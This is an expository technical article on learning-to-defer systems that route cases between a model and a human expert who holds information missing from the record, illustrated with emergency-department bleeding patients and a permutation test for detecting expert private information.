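# Learning to defer when the human expert has information the model lacks

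## What the model sees and what the expert sees

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system divides cases between a model and a human expert. The trained system either answers a case or passes it to the expert, taking into account how good the expert is likely to be at cases of that sort. Researchers have studied it on chest X-rays, offensive tweets and bank fraud. In many of its intended uses, though, the expert knows things about the case that nobody entered into the computer, so the system has to decide whether to defer without that information.

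When a patient arrives at an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, a physician must decide whether to admit them or send them home. US and international guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula over nine facts: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and the presence of heart failure, liver disease, fainting or black stools. The score runs from 0 to 23, and the guidelines treat a patient with 0 or 1 as safe to discharge. It leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that blood thinners may not be in the patient's electronic record either, for instance if the patient has had little contact with the health system. Two patients with the same nine values get the same score, but by asking them, the physician can learn that only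 one takes a blood thinner.

$X$ stands for the recorded features, which are everything the model receives as input about a case. $U$ is the expert's private information, which is anything the expert knows about the case that is not in $X$. $M$ is the expert's decision, here to admit or discharge, and $Y$ is the actual outcome. For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues count an adverse outcome if the patient needs an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dies within 30 days, or goes home and is readmitted within 30 days. Admitting a patient then amounts to predicting that one of these will happen. The model's own prediction is $h(X)$. The router, also called the rejector, is $r(X)$, which equals 1 when the system defers to the expert and 0 when the model keeps the case. The router is a function of $X$ alone, so like the model, it has no information about the blood thinners.

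### What private information looks like

Whether a fact is private depends on what the model receives. The Glasgow-Blatchford formula reduces the pulse to a yes-or-no value, so a physician who reads the actual number has private information if the model receives only that value, but not if it receives the number. Similarly, if the intake form adds a box for blood thinners and the model receives the answer, that fact moves from $U$ to $X$.

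Some of $U$ is easy to record. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that predicts recovery in comatose patients from brain-wave recordings, while the physicians also have a series of ordinary test results. Other private information is hard to record. A doctor picks up a patient's emotional state from how they look and what they describe, and a teacher checks a software recommendation against a student's body language. Holstein and colleagues argue that such impressions are hard for people to turn into data fields without losing the context that made them useful, which is partly why models lack them.

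Child-welfare hotlines are a well-studied example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible maltreatment should lead to an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes what they have to go on: hundreds of administrative data elements about the family, which the county's risk tool condenses into one score, and also whatever the caller said, which the tool does not use. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, had an even plainer division. The text of new referrals never reached the state's servers, so the developers could not build it into the algorithm. The workers, meanwhile, heard the full call narrative read aloud before anyone consulted the score, and they could have looked up nearly everything the algorithm used. On paper, then, they had almost all of $X$ and $U$ as well. (Whether a person can make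 good use of hundreds of data elements during a meeting is another matter.)

The deployed models predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home, whereas the workers assess whether the child is at risk. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that many children at risk need help short of removal. A worker who rightly sends an investigator to such a family is counted as wrong when judged against the recorded $Y$. So an expert can look worse than a model simply because the expert is judged on an outcome they weren't trying to predict.

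*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example from customer service. A representative decides on a compensation offer based partly on the emotion in the caller's voice, which an old computer system can't store. Because the emotion isn't recorded, it can mislead a model that learns from those past offers.

### The loss that a deferral system minimises

A deferral system has one objective for the whole pair. Where the router keeps the case, the system pays for the model's mistakes. Where the router defers, it pays for the expert's mistakes plus any fee $c(X)$ for the expert's time:

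$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(Y,h(X)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\}+\big(\ell(Y,M)+c(X)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=1\}\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and the expectation runs over cases. If every error costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0, the best router has a simple form. It defers at $x$ when

$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)-c(x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x).$$

The left side is the expert's accuracy on cases with those features, less the fee. The right side is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from $x$. If the model is right in 80% of such cases and the expert in 88%, the system should defer when the fee is worth 0.05 of an error, but not when it is worth 0.10. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same comparison for numerical predictions and several experts, where a consultation is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee.

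To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases with features, outcomes and expert decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes the ordinary fully supervised version, in which the learner observes the true label and whether each expert got it right. That data does not include $U$, which shows up only indirectly, in how often the expert was correct.

### From the broken leg to learning to defer

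The worry about facts outside the formula is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given night. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation, but nobody would have included a term for broken legs, because they are too rare for anyone to estimate their effect. Meehl did not think this example justified overruling formulas freely. The same book reviewed studies in which formulas mostly did as well as clinicians or better, and Meehl later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions.

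Computer scientists approached the problem by letting models decline to answer. In rejection learning, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s, each case the model declines adds a fixed penalty to its loss, so it declines when its confidence is low, regardless of who then handles the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the actual decision-maker's loss and named the result learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them. They also proved that the two methods coincide when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, so any advantage of learning to defer comes from variation in the expert's performance.

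Work on learning to defer has allowed for private information from the start. Madras and colleagues gave their decision-maker auxiliary data that the model never receives, and made the router a function of $X$ only. Much later work builds on the training method that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treat "defer" as an extra class and train a single network with a loss whose minimiser is the optimal rule above. They note in the introduction that the expert may have side information that the learner lacks, for example for privacy reasons, and that the hard task is to work out when to defer without access to it.

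### Where the assumption fails

Nothing in the loss rules out private information. $M$ can depend on $U$ in any way at all. The restriction lies in the router, which can act only on the expert's accuracy averaged over $U$ at each $x$:

$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(M=Y\mid X=x,U)\;\big|\;X=x\big]$$

Averaging over $U$ does no harm if, at a given $x$, the same decider is better for every value of $U$. Routing by recorded features relies on this assumption, and private information can easily make it false.

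Suppose 100 bleeding patients have identical recorded features, and 20 of them take blood thinners. The model answers "discharge" for all 100, which is right for 7 of the 20 and 68 of the other 80, or 75 in total. The physician asks about medication and gets 19 of the 20 right, but is overcautious with the rest and gets only 52 of the 80 right, or 71 in total. The router compares 75 with 71 and leaves every case with the model. Sending only the 20 to the physician would have given 87 correct answers, but the router can't identify them from $X$, so it made no error given the information it has. It also can't have the physician ask about medication before it decides who should handle the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) notes that the standard formulation treats the information available to each expert as fixed.

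Experiments rarely test experts who have information the model lacks, because most of them simulate the expert. Madras and colleagues did give their simulated decision-makers extra information. For criminal defendants, it was whether the person went on to reoffend violently, which settles the answer for those who did and adds nothing for the others. The decision-maker's error rate was 24%, against 29% for the baseline model. For health-insurance data, it was the patient's main condition group, and the error rates were 16% and 21%. But to make an expert's skill uneven, they flipped 30% of its predictions for younger defendants or for male patients. The router learned to avoid deferring to the expert on those groups, which it could do because $X$ included age and sex.

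Later simulations mostly leave out the extra facts that the expert has. For the image collection CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag used an expert who labels the first $k$ of ten classes perfectly and guesses on the others. A good image classifier can largely tell from the picture whether it belongs to one of those $k$ classes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) reports that most researchers simulate experts by adding errors to the true labels, at rates that depend on a single feature or on none. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 more elaborate fraud analysts, whose error rates vary with many features of the application and sometimes with the model's score. These are better experts to learn from, but which cases they handle well still depends on the recorded features. Because the simulation starts from the true label,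 such an expert can carry information about $Y$ that $X$ lacks. But the simulation includes no hidden fact, like the blood thinner, that makes the expert reliable on one patient and unreliable on another with the same record.

The cause is mostly a shortage of data. Alves and colleagues found only two public real-world datasets suitable for training systems with several experts, one with 4,374 chest X-rays and the other with 1,471 tweets. In both, people labelled an image or text that a model could also receive, so these datasets don't help much with knowledge a clinician gains at the bedside.

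### Private information, better use of the record, and luck

An expert may outperform a model on a group of cases because the expert has private information, makes better use of the same features, or is lucky. Writers on complementarity, where human and model together do better than either alone, already distinguish the first two explanations. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses an earlier model of complementarity based on asymmetries of information and of capability.

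A short argument shows how deep the difference goes. Take an expert who works from the record alone. For anyone who already has $X$, this expert's decision tells nothing further about $Y$, a property that statisticians call conditional independence. The expert's accuracy at $x$ is then

$$P(M=Y\mid x)=\sum_y P(M=y\mid x)\,P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x),$$

since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The right side is again the accuracy of the best possible model on $X$. So an expert without private information may well beat the model that a hospital happens to own, but not the best model that the record allows.

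Mozannar and Sontag give an example with both kinds of advantage. Their model can only separate classes with a flat boundary, and the expert is perfect on two clusters where the model does badly. In one cluster, the classes are divided by a complicated curved boundary that a richer model would learn with enough data. In the other, the classes overlap completely in $X$, so no amount of data will separate them, and the expert tells them apart using side information. A router trained today treats the two clusters alike, because in both the expert is right and the model is often wrong.

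Luck is easier to deal with, though it can produce a large lead in a small sample. If an expert and a model are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then over 50 cases the expert will get at least five more right than the model about one time in eight. Over 5,000 cases, the same lead of ten percentage points would almost never happen by chance.

An expert can have private information and still be less accurate than the model overall, so comparing their accuracies is a poor way to find out whether the expert knows anything extra. Alur and colleagues construct a case in which the outcome is the sum of $X$, $U$ and noise, and the expert sees only the signs of $X$ and $U$. An algorithm that uses the exact value of $X$ can beat this expert by a wide margin, even though the expert's guess contains information about $U$ that the algorithm lacks. They found much the same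 with the real bleeding patients. Physicians' decisions carried information missing from the score's inputs, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

The operator's next step depends on why the expert does better than the model. If the expert merely reads the scans better, more data or a stronger model should close the gap, but a router trained against the old model will then keep sending cases to a person unnecessarily. If the expert has learned something from talking to the patient, retraining on the same fields will not help. The operator must then keep the expert involved or add the missing information to the record.

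*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated a human and a model, both fitted by linear regression, and varied how many features they shared. The best combination relied more on giving different cases to different deciders when they shared many features, and more on blending the two judgments within a single case when they shared few. These are only linear simulations, but they suggest that private information favours combining the expert's answer with the model's, whereas a standard deferral system has to pick one and discard the other.

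## How well a router can do without seeing the private information

A system that must choose either the model's answer or the expert's can still benefit from what the expert knows. The router can learn how often physicians are right about patients with a given record, even though it never sees whether a particular patient takes a blood thinner. Physicians who ask about medication are right more often.

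### Choosing the better decider for each record

The deferral loss is an average over cases, and the router may choose separately at each value $x$ of the recorded features, so the best system simply takes the cheaper option at every $x$. When every error costs 1, that gives the rule from the previous section: defer when the expert's accuracy at $x$, less the fee, exceeds the accuracy of the model's best answer. The highest accuracy any router can reach, net of fees, is therefore

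$$V_X=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{P(M=Y\mid X)-c(X),\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid X)\big\}\Big].$$

Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule without a fee. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues added a constant fee and extended the rule to a model that is already trained, using its actual accuracy at $x$ in place of the best possible accuracy. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the same comparison for a fixed model in terms of expected losses.

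$U$ enters this formula only through the expert's average accuracy at each $x$. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that an expert who uses $U$ can beat even the best possible model that sees only $X$.

However, the training decisions must come from experts who had $U$ when they decided. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist who can read the patient's medical records while the model gets only the X-ray. If a hospital builds its training set by asking radiologists to label X-rays alone, their labels will not reflect those records. As shown earlier, experts without $U$ can't beat the best model on $X$, so once the model is good enough, deferring to them does not improve the router's performance in training.

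### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A hospital must decide whether to admit or discharge each patient, and patient records are of two equally common types. Among patients with *ambiguous* records, 50% need admission, so the best model is right 50% of the time. Among patients with *clear* records, 10% need admission, so a model that always answers "discharge" is right 90% of the time. Physicians examine every patient the router sends them, and they decide correctly for 80% of patients with ambiguous records and 85% of those with clear records. For now, we ignore the cost of their time.

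The model alone scores 0.70 and the physicians alone score 0.825. The best router without information about what any examination will find sends the ambiguous records to the physicians and leaves the clear ones with the model, for a score of $(0.80+0.90)/2=0.85$. This is higher than either score alone, and the physicians see only half the patients.

The router lacks information about whether the examination is telling, meaning that it settles the answer. The examination is telling in 60% of the ambiguous cases and 10% of the clear ones. In the remaining ambiguous cases, the physician guesses. We assume that whether an examination is telling is independent of whether the patient needs admission, so the model does equally well either way.

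| Record | Examination | Share of all patients | Model's accuracy | Physician's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | telling | 30% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | not telling | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clear | telling | 5% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clear | not telling | 45% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The table also shows what happens if the hospital trains its router on the decisions of physicians who reviewed the charts without examining anyone. Those physicians would be correct on 50% of the ambiguous records and 83% of the clear ones. With even a tiny fee, the router would leave every patient with the model. Accuracy would be 0.70 instead of 0.85, although the physicians on the ward would be no less accurate than before.

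### The cost of not seeing it case by case

Suppose a router can identify in advance which examinations will be telling, but not what they will show. Among the ambiguous records, it refers only the 60% whose examinations will be telling and lets the model guess the others. Accuracy stays at 0.80, and the hospital avoids 40% of those referrals. Among the clear records, it refers the 10% whose examinations will be telling, which raises accuracy from 0.90 to $0.10\times1+0.90\times0.90=0.91$. Over all patients, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.855 and referrals fall from 50% to 35%. In this example, then, the ordinary router's inability to identify telling examinations mostly wastes physicians' time and causes few extra errors.

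That depends on the fee. Suppose a consultation costs as much as 0.35 of an error. Referring an ambiguous record gains only 0.30 on average, so the ordinary router refers nobody and scores 0.70. The informed router still refers the telling ambiguous cases, where the gain is 0.50, and scores 0.745 after fees. The loss from not seeing $U$ has grown from half a point to four and a half. In general, if $T$ stands for whatever the informed router knows in advance and the model's answer stays the same, the loss is

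$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{P(M=Y\mid X,T)-c,\;P(h(X)=Y\mid X,T)\}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{P(M=Y\mid X)-c,\;P(h(X)=Y\mid X)\}\big].$$

It can't be negative, because an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

Counting the cases where the model was wrong and the expert was right overstates this loss, because the expert is sometimes right by luck. Jitkrittum and colleagues define an ideal router that defers in roughly these cases, as an upper limit, and note that nobody could run it because it needs the true label. Among the ambiguous records whose examination is not telling, the physician guesses at random and so is right on half of the cases the model gets wrong. A router with hindsight would therefore score 0.90 on ambiguous records, ten points above the informed router, but no advance knowledge about the patients could achieve that gain.

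The physician could do the routing instead. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this reverse handoff, in which a person decides whether to pass a case to a machine. Each side sees only some features and has to treat cases that look identical to it in the same way, so people will also hand over some cases they should keep, and vice versa. In the hospital, a physician could reach the full 0.91 by examining every patient with a clear record, keeping the cases where the examination was informative and giving the rest to the model, but the hospital would have to pay for all of those examinations.

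When the human chooses which cases to give the model, this also changes which model is best. Greenwood and colleagues describe a flight-booking agent whose users never give it business trips. Its designer should train it only on personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business travel. The best model for the team can be arbitrarily better for the team than the model that is most accurate on its own, and finding it is computationally hard in general. A router that sees only $X$ avoids part of this difficulty, because the patients it keeps for the model at a given $x$ are typical of all patients at that $x$.

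### Follow the expert, ignore the expert, or reverse the answer

For yes-or-no questions, paying for a physician's answer and then discarding the model's usually isn't wasteful, and a counting argument explains why.

Among patients with the same $x$, the model's answer is the same, and the only difference available to the system is the physician's answer $M$, which is 0 or 1. A rule for using $M$ assigns a final answer to each value, so there are four possible rules: always 0, always 1, follow $M$, and reverse $M$. The better of the two constant rules is the model's own best answer, and following $M$ is deferral. The router can already choose either of these, so a more elaborate method of combining the two answers can beat it only at an $x$ where reversing the physician's answer is more accurate than both. Choosing among the four rules at random doesn't help, since it only averages their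 accuracies.

For the ambiguous records the four rules score 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20. For the clear ones, with 0 meaning discharge, they score 0.90, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.15. Reversal wins only if

$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)<\min_y P(Y=y\mid X=x),$$

so the physician would have to be right less than half the time on ambiguous records, or less than 10% of the time on clear ones. An expert who is merely too cautious never gets there. If physicians estimate the risk correctly from everything they know and admit anyone above some threshold, the patients they admit are on average at least as risky as those they send home, however badly they chose the threshold. Reversal needs an expert whose answers point the wrong way, for instance because they consistently misread a sign.

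When some errors are worse than others, the count of four stays the same, but it matters whether the expert weighs errors as the system's owner does. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses a principal who can act on a public prediction or delegate to an agent who has a private yes-or-no signal and possibly different preferences. Delegating is strictly better only if the signal can lead the agent to either action and the principal would choose the same action as the agent after seeing either signal.

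One of Xu's results is less obvious: a better-informed agent can make delegation worse. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants an investigation whenever the risk is above 0.3, but a worker who finds investigations burdensome wants one only above 0.6. On a referral with a recorded risk of 0.7, a vague phone call might move the risk to 0.65 or 0.75, and the worker investigates either way. A more informative call might move it to 0.5 or 0.9. The worker now drops the cases at 0.5, which the agency would have investigated. (These figures are invented too.)

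### When combining the answers does better

The counting argument holds only when the outcome and the expert's answer are both binary and the loss depends only on the final yes or no. If any of these conditions is relaxed, combining the model's prediction with the expert's answer can do better than choosing one of them.

Suppose the physicians also report whether the examination was conclusive. For clear records, the system can then follow the physicians when it was and use the model's answer when it wasn't. This again gives 0.91, but it requires examining every patient.

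The system should not simply follow whoever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider parties who each report a calibrated probability, meaning that of the cases to which a party gives 70%, 70% turn out positive. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A calibrated physician's 95% is right on average over all the cases that receive that number, but it may be far off among those where the model disagrees. The exception is complete certainty, which the telling examinations provide and no further information can change. Short of certainty, Peng and colleagues argue that guarantees need data on the parties' predictions and the outcomes together, which is the kind of data used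 to train systems that learn to defer.

With more than two classes, deferral can be much less accurate than combining what the model and the expert know. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) construct a task with four equally likely labels, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model sees one fact, perhaps from the vital signs, and the expert learns the other, perhaps from the patient's oral history. Each can narrow the label down to two candidates and then has to guess, so each is right half the time, and no router can do better than that. A model given both facts is always right. "Asking for the information instead of handing over the decision" covers this use of the expert's observation as an input. Combination also helps under graded losses such as squared error, because a number between two estimates can be closer to the truth than either;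 "Finding the cases where human judgment adds information" covers those gains.

### How trained routers fall short of the best rule

The best rule assumes that the router knows both accuracies at every $x$. Real routers estimate them, or leave one out.

Many systems still defer whenever the model has low confidence, as in rejection learning. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this matches the best rule at every referral rate if ranking cases by the model's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by how much more accurate the model is than the second decider. This condition holds in the case Madras and colleagues identified, where the second decider is equally accurate on all cases, and in the hospital, where physicians help most on the records where the model is least accurate.

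Having private information does not imply that physicians help most where the model is unsure. Suppose instead that examinations never help with ambiguous records, so physicians are right on 50% of them. Examinations settle 60% of the clear records, and physicians match the model's accuracy on the rest, which makes them right on about 96% of clear records overall. A router that defers when the model is unsure sends physicians all the ambiguous records and scores 0.70, the same as the model alone. Sending them the clear records would score 0.73 with the same number of referrals. Jitkrittum and colleagues found this kind of failure when the second decider was a specialist, good on only some inputs, and when labels were so noisy that nobody could predict them.

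Estimating the expert's accuracy requires expert decisions, which are usually scarce. In the hospital, physicians whose true accuracy on clear records is about 85% will still score 90% or better in about 40% of samples of 20 patients, and the router would then wrongly prefer them to the model. With 200 patients, the chance falls to about 3%. For the ambiguous records, 20 patients are plenty because the gap is 30 points. A wrong choice lowers accuracy only by the gap between the two deciders, so the mistakes that are easiest to make also reduce accuracy the least. But real records come in far more than two types, and most types will have no labelled cases.

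Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, faced this problem with CoDoC, a system that uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to defer. They had the right kind of data: the score, the opinion clinicians gave in practice, and an outcome confirmed by biopsy or laboratory test. But one of the American mammography training sets held 7,074 examinations and only about 30 cancers. With so few positive cases, many cut-offs on the score fit the data equally well but may perform differently on new patients, so the team smoothed the estimated score distributions to settle on one. On held-out British screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard two-reader process, with equivalent cancer detection. For tuberculosis, it improved on both the clinicians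 and the model with three of five commercial products. With the other two, no way of deferring on the score would have given a significant gain.

When expert decisions are scarce, training in stages can make better use of them. Charusaie and colleagues analyse a method that fits the model on the many cases with outcomes but no expert decision, and saves the few cases with both for training the router. This can tighten the bound on the system's error when the model class contains the best classifier. When the model class is too simple to contain it, training the model and router together can do better, because the model can then concentrate on the cases the router won't send to the expert.

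Mozannar and Sontag instead trained a predictor of the expert's mistakes on 5,000 images with human labels, then used it to fill in the missing expert data for 50,000 more. Their system reached 96.3% accuracy. A baseline that compared separately trained confidence scores reached 95.1%, about the same as the human annotators alone. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces expert queries during training by choosing, for each case, which expert to consult and with what probability.

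*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses as few as 20 labelled examples per expert. But its simulated experts, like the CIFAR-10 expert described earlier, are perfect on a fixed set of image classes. There is no reason to expect 20 examples to be enough when an expert's accuracy depends on how often patients with a given record mention something useful.

Even a well-estimated router goes out of date if experts start getting $U$ more or less often. Suppose a hospital counts each consultation as equivalent to 0.10 of an error, then moves consultations to video, so that the examination settles 10% of ambiguous cases instead of 60%. Physicians' accuracy on those cases falls from 0.80 to 0.55, and a referral no longer prevents enough errors to justify the consultation. Checks on the records or the model's accuracy will not reveal the change, because both stay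 the same.

Mou and colleagues replace $P(M=Y\mid X=x)$ with a version that varies over time and train the router on the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They had fatigue in mind, but the rule treats an expert's loss of access to information the same way. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators, their router scored between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points higher than a fixed one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* also allows the set of available experts, and the inputs on which each is accurate, to change over time.

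Improvements are harder to detect, because the system observes the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If a new bedside test let physicians settle 70% of the clear records, their accuracy on clear records would rise to 0.95, above the model's 0.90. But the router sends them no clear records, so the improvement would go undetected. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases just to gather feedback. In the hospital, while the physicians' accuracy was still 0.85, each such referral would add 0.05 errors on average and incur the fee.

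## Testing whether experts know something the record does not

A hospital can check whether its physicians have private information without observing that information. It needs past cases with the recorded features $X$, the physicians' decisions $M$ and the outcomes $Y$. Decisions based on the record alone are independent of the outcomes given $X$. So if the decisions help to predict $Y$ among patients with identical records, and don't themselves change the outcomes, something outside $X$ must have influenced the decisions.

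### Why comparing accuracy can't answer the question

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the constructed case mentioned earlier:

$$Y=X+U+\varepsilon_1,\qquad M=\operatorname{sign}(X)+\operatorname{sign}(U)+\varepsilon_2.$$

$X$ is uniform between −2 and 2, $U$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and both noise terms are normal with variance 1. The expert notices only the sign of each factor, counts it as +1 or −1, and is somewhat inconsistent from case to case. The model predicts $X$, which is the best possible forecast from the record.

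The model's error is $U+\varepsilon_1$, so its mean squared error is $1/3+1=1.33$. The expert's mean squared error is 2.67, with $1/3$ from rounding $X$ to ±1, another $1/3$ from rounding $U$, and 1 from each noise term. It is still 1.92 after the best linear rescaling of the expert's forecasts.

A second expert ignores $U$ and reports $\operatorname{sign}(X)+\varepsilon_2$. This expert's mean squared error is $1/3$ from rounding $X$, $1/3$ from missing $U$, and 2 from the noise, for a total of 2.67, the same as the first expert's. The two are equally accurate, although only the first has private information. The first expert's forecast is still useful to someone who has the model, because adding a quarter of $M-\operatorname{sign}(X)$ to the model's prediction lowers the mean squared error from 1.33 to about 1.21, while the second expert's forecast can't lower it at all.

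### Swapping decisions between matched cases

Alur and colleagues' test, which they call ExpertTest, starts from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing to the record:

$$H_0:\; Y\perp M\mid X.$$

Suppose two patients have identical records $x$. A physician admitted one and discharged the other, and only one of them later had an adverse outcome. Under the null hypothesis $H_0$ that the physician knew only the record, the admitted patient was equally likely to be the one with the adverse outcome or the one without it. This is because the probability of the decisions $m_1, m_2$ and outcomes $y_1, y_2$ is $P(y_1\mid x)P(m_1\mid x)P(y_2\mid x)P(m_2\mid x)$, which stays the same when $m_1$ and $m_2$ are swapped. A physician who admits the patient with the adverse outcome in far more than half of such pairs is probably using information that is not in the record.

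The test applies this idea to a whole dataset:

1. Find the two cases with the closest recorded features and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are $L$ pairs.
2. Compute the expert's loss on the real data, $F(D_0)$. This could be the number of wrong decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a fair coin, and on heads exchange the two expert decisions. Leave the records and outcomes where they are, and compute the loss on the altered dataset.
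4. Do this $K$ times, to get the losses $F(D_1),\dots,F(D_K)$.
5. Let $\tau$ be the fraction of altered datasets with a lower loss than the real one, tossing a coin for each tie. Reject $H_0$ if $\tau$ is at most the chosen level $\alpha$.

A small $\tau$ means that swapping decisions between apparently identical cases almost always worsens the expert's performance. This value can be read as a p-value, the chance that an expert without private information would have done this well by luck. The tester also does not need to model the expert, because swapping reuses decisions that physicians made. Drawing new decisions for each patient would require the probability that a physician admits someone with that record.

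With squared error, a swap raises the loss by $2(y_1-y_2)(m_1-m_2)$. If an expert's forecasts are all too high by the same amount, the result doesn't change, because the bias cancels in $m_1-m_2$. The swap raises the loss whenever the expert gave the higher forecast to the case with the higher outcome, so the test can detect information in inaccurate forecasts. In simulations of the example above, with 1,000 cases, 100 pairs and 100 altered datasets, Alur and colleagues rejected $H_0$ at the 5% level in 94% of runs. When they matched cases on $U$ as well as $X$, which left the expert with no private information, they rejected it in 3% of runs.

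### What the guarantee costs

A Type I error is a rejection when $H_0$ is true, which here means crediting the expert with private information that doesn't exist. Alur and colleagues prove that its probability satisfies

$$P(\tau\le\alpha)\;\le\;\alpha+\Big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\Big)+\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

The tester chooses $\alpha$. The last term comes from using a finite number of altered datasets, and making it smaller only takes more computing time. With $K=1000$ it is about 0.001.

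The middle term is the price of imperfect matches. For a pair with records $x$ and $x'$ and decisions $m$ and $m'$, let

$$r=\frac{P(M=m\mid x)\,P(M=m'\mid x')}{P(M=m'\mid x)\,P(M=m\mid x')},\qquad \varepsilon=\max_{\text{pairs}}\left|\frac{1}{1+r}-\frac12\right|.$$

The ratio $r$ compares the probability of the two decisions as observed with the probability of the same decisions swapped. If the records are identical, $r=1$, so a fair coin is correct and the middle term is zero. Otherwise, $\varepsilon$ measures how far from fair the coin should have been in the worst pair.

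This term grows quickly. Suppose that in the worst pair the observed arrangement is just 1% more likely than the swapped one. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0025, which adds 0.22 to the bound with 100 pairs and 0.92 with 1,000. The bound treats every pair as if it were the worst one, so the true error may be far smaller. But it can also be large. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three features, where the outcome and the expert's forecast were each the sum of the features plus separate noise, so the expert had no private information. When they used all 500 cases to make 250 pairs, the test rejected every time. In a loosely matched pair, one case often has higher features, so it tends to have both the higher outcome and the higher forecast. Swapping the two forecasts then makes them less accurate, even though the expert used only the record.

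Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but requires accepting worse matches. If the expert's decision probabilities change smoothly with $X$, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $d$ the number of features. With nine continuous features, halving the distance between matched patients takes about 512 times as many patients. The theory does not require outcomes to change smoothly with $X$, because if physicians are equally likely to admit at $x$ and at $x'$, the swap is fair under $H_0$ even if one patient is at much higher risk.

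### The bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. About 42% had an adverse outcome. They first compared the physicians with simple rules that admit every patient whose Glasgow-Blatchford score is above a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it sends home.

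| Decision rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Admit if score above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Admit if score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Admit if score above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Admit if score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The score is much more accurate than the physicians, 0.79 to 0.55. However, the rule that achieves 0.79 sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome, while the physicians send home about 1%. The physicians evidently weren't trying to maximise accuracy. It is fairer to compare them with the score at a threshold of 1 or 2, which gives up a point or two of sensitivity and spares many patients an admission. These comparisons don't show whether the physicians could tell apart two patients with the same nine values.

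The researchers matched patients on the nine inputs in the coarse form that the score uses, which produced many exact pairs. They made 1,000 altered datasets for each row.

| Pairs ($L$) | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower the loss | $\tau$ | Pairs not identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 | none |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | none |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | <0.001 | none |
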